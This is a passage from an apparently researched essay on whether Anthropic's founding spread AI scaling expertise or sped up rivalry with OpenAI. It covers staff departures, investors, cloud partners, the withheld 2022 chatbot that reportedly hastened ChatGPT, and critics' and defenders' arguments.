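Whether that experience then reached other laboratories is mostly conjecture. Nobody has publicly traced an important model of 2021 to 2023 to someone who learned the work at Anthropic, though such a link would be as easy to miss as the ones through OpenAI's former staff. EleutherAI's volunteers got advice from researchers at Anthropic, but also from researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI.

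Later departures from Anthropic don't help much in answering this question. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over safety, wrote that he had also done pretraining research at OpenAI during the previous three years. He brought experience from OpenAI to Anthropic, and after resigning he joined demonstrations for a slowdown. John Schulman, one of ChatGPT's makers, did work at Anthropic before joining Murati's company, but he had spent nearly nine years at OpenAI first. It is almost impossible to say which employer's knowledge people like these carried.

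### What investors and cloud companies saw

Anthropic had to share some information with its investors. In April 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried led a $580 million funding round, according to Rajiv Singh (2026) in Open Magazine. His exchange, FTX, held non-voting shares worth about $500 million and collapsed that November. Its creditors later sold the stake to new owners. Buying shares would not in itself have taught them how to train a model, and there is no sign that they received technical documents.

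Investors do learn about plans and budgets. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on a document Anthropic had shown investors, which described a future model needing about 10²⁵ operations to train, roughly 30 times as many as GPT-3. A competitor could infer how much Anthropic expected to spend, but not how to keep such a training run stable. Anthropic and OpenAI worried about the same kind of leak in 2026 as they prepared to sell shares. Reuters reported that executives pressed their bankers for news of the other company's plans, and that some banks separated the teams advising each company.

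Cloud companies are more likely to have learned from Anthropic. They can see how many chips a customer uses and which parts of their systems fail, and a customer of this size will ask for changes. Anthropic made Google its preferred cloud provider in early 2023, but Google had already trained PaLM and had little to learn. Amazon had more to gain. In 2024 Anthropic announced that its engineers were writing low-level code for Amazon's Trainium chips and working with the chips' designers on later versions. This work clearly passed expertise from Anthropic to Amazon, but it came well after the first Claude and helped Amazon more with hardware than with language models.

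This route has probably become more important as Anthropic has grown. In 2021 and 2022 it was a small customer. By October 2026 it had raised $141 billion and committed to buying about $800 billion of computing, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Commitments of that size give suppliers a strong reason to learn what a large training run requires.

### The chatbot that Anthropic held back

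In the summer of 2022 Anthropic had a working chatbot, and its staff argued about whether to release it. Some feared that a successful launch would make other laboratories rush out their own chatbots and spend less time testing them. Singh writes that Amodei shared enough of this worry to keep Claude private. The company let a few partners test it, including Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo. They had been using it for months by the public launch in March 2023. These partners could learn what Claude was good at, but they couldn't see how Anthropic had trained it.

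In late 2022 OpenAI heard that Anthropic was secretly working on a chatbot, and Sam Altman immediately told employees to speed up a competing product, according to four people familiar with the matter cited by Reuters. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later, on 30 November. Reuters concludes that the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly without the rivalry.

The account is believable because four people, though unnamed, describe a specific instruction, and because it fits the way OpenAI launched ChatGPT, as a free research preview with little publicity. OpenAI could not have developed the model from nothing in two weeks, so it must already have had a language model trained on human feedback and most of what it needed for a chat window, and it needed to learn nothing from Anthropic except that Anthropic might launch first.

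How much time this saved is uncertain. If OpenAI would otherwise have held its chatbot until GPT-4 launched on 14 March 2023, the rumour brought ChatGPT forward by three and a half months. OpenAI might have waited longer without any competition, but it had other competitors. Meta had put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on the web in August 2022, and DeepMind had described its chatbot Sparrow in September. Neither seems to have caused the same alarm, perhaps because OpenAI's leaders knew what their former colleagues could do.

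Anthropic's expertise mattered here because it made the threat credible. OpenAI reacted to a rumour and used its own methods, so a company with a completely different technique could have had the same effect.

Two years later, Amodei still defended the decision to wait, telling Time, "I suspect it was the right thing to do." He may be right that a public launch in the summer would have started the race earlier. But keeping a product private does little to prevent a race once competitors know it exists.

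The rivalry has lasted. Reuters' *OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a longer version of the same story, quotes Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI evaluation company Arena and expects a release from either company to prompt one from the other soon afterwards. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, also blames the split for a race towards more powerful models. This is good evidence that founding a competitor changed the pace of releases, but it has almost no bearing on whether anyone copied Anthropic's methods.

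### Was it a mistake to start a competitor?

Critics in the AI safety community fault the founders for their work on GPT and accuse them of starting a company that promised safety but competed on capabilities. They think that scaling GPT and founding Anthropic each brought dangerous AI so much closer that no later safety work could make up for it. They also think Anthropic repeated a pattern already set by DeepMind and OpenAI, in which people worried about AI found a laboratory, recruit engineers who share the worry, come to depend on large technology companies for computing power, and end up racing.

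The evidence that Anthropic increased rivalry is stronger than the evidence that it spread knowledge of scaling. Anthropic became a capable competitor and hastened the release of ChatGPT. But by the end of 2021, at least six other companies or partnerships had announced models larger than Anthropic's, and none is known to have learned how from Anthropic. The critics concede that Anthropic's early releases were not major advances on what others already offered. Anthropic was behind the leaders and released no models or training code, so it had few scaling secrets to give away.

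Part of their complaint is about broken trust. Some early supporters understood that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and felt misled when its plans for much larger models became public in 2023. Employees have described this restraint as an early priority, not a promise. The dispute is about what Anthropic owed its supporters, and resolving it wouldn't show that other laboratories learned anything.

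Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype and was one of Anthropic's first investors, has responded to criticism of investors like him. He thinks the founders would have raised as much money without him, perhaps on better terms, because well-known AI researchers can easily raise venture capital. He says they chose investors who cared about safety because they did not want the pursuit of profit to shape their early strategy. He concedes that having such investors may have helped with recruiting.

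Tallinn has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it is plausible, since investors have since put large sums into several other companies started by people from OpenAI. However, the argument is a much better defense of the investors than of the founders. If money was easy to find, the founders' decision to leave and compete was the one that mattered, because their expertise was scarcer than the funding. Tallinn also accepts that it is fair to object to investing in something one considers dangerous, even when a single refusal would change nothing.

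Zac Hatfield-Dodds joined Anthropic in 2021 and co-wrote that December's paper. He rejects the critics' case as one-sided and says many of its factual claims are wrong. He doesn't consider Karen Hao, whose book the critics rely on, a reliable source on Anthropic, and he thinks commercial success can be part of a good safety strategy. He has also written down what would make him resign, such as a serious breach of the company's safety policy.

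He gave no detailed rebuttal and says that some of what he knows isn't public. His confidence is therefore evidence of what a well-informed employee believes, but outsiders can't check the basis for it. His doubts about Hao matter more for the history of GPT-3, where her reporting supplies much of the detail, than for what spread from Anthropic. Reuters found its own sources for the ChatGPT story.

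A broader defence is that people who worry about AI need to be among those who know how to build it, because if they all refuse, the field is left to people who care less and progress slows only slightly. By 2022 so many laboratories had learned to train large models that one group's refusal could not have kept the skill rare, which supports this argument. Anthropic's early research also gives it some support. The prompt that made small models worse at other tasks did almost no harm to large ones, so researchers working only with small models would have reached the wrong conclusion. But the model used for that discovery was less than a third of GPT-3's size, so the finding shows the value of having a large model to study but doesn't justify having the largest.

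Anthropic goes further and says its success can improve its competitors. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company wants a "race to the top on safety", in which firms compete to be careful. The claim that good practice spreads this way has some support, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind published policies on handling dangerous capabilities soon after Anthropic published its own in September 2023. But Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. They worry mainly about what Anthropic is doing now, with more than 5,000 employees, especially its use of AI to build better AI.

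The founders have had similar doubts. One of them called the company's growth a "success disaster" and asked whether they might be accidentally making things worse. 龙 attributes the phrase to Daniela Amodei, while 量子位 attributes it to Jack Clark.

The need for expertise doesn't by itself justify starting a company, because the founders already had it at OpenAI and could have kept it up at DeepMind. They lacked authority over how others used their work, and they left after OpenAI refused to let Amodei's safety team block product launches. The case for founding Anthropic therefore depends on what the founders have done with that authority, and whether having it was worth adding a competitor that OpenAI would hurry to beat.
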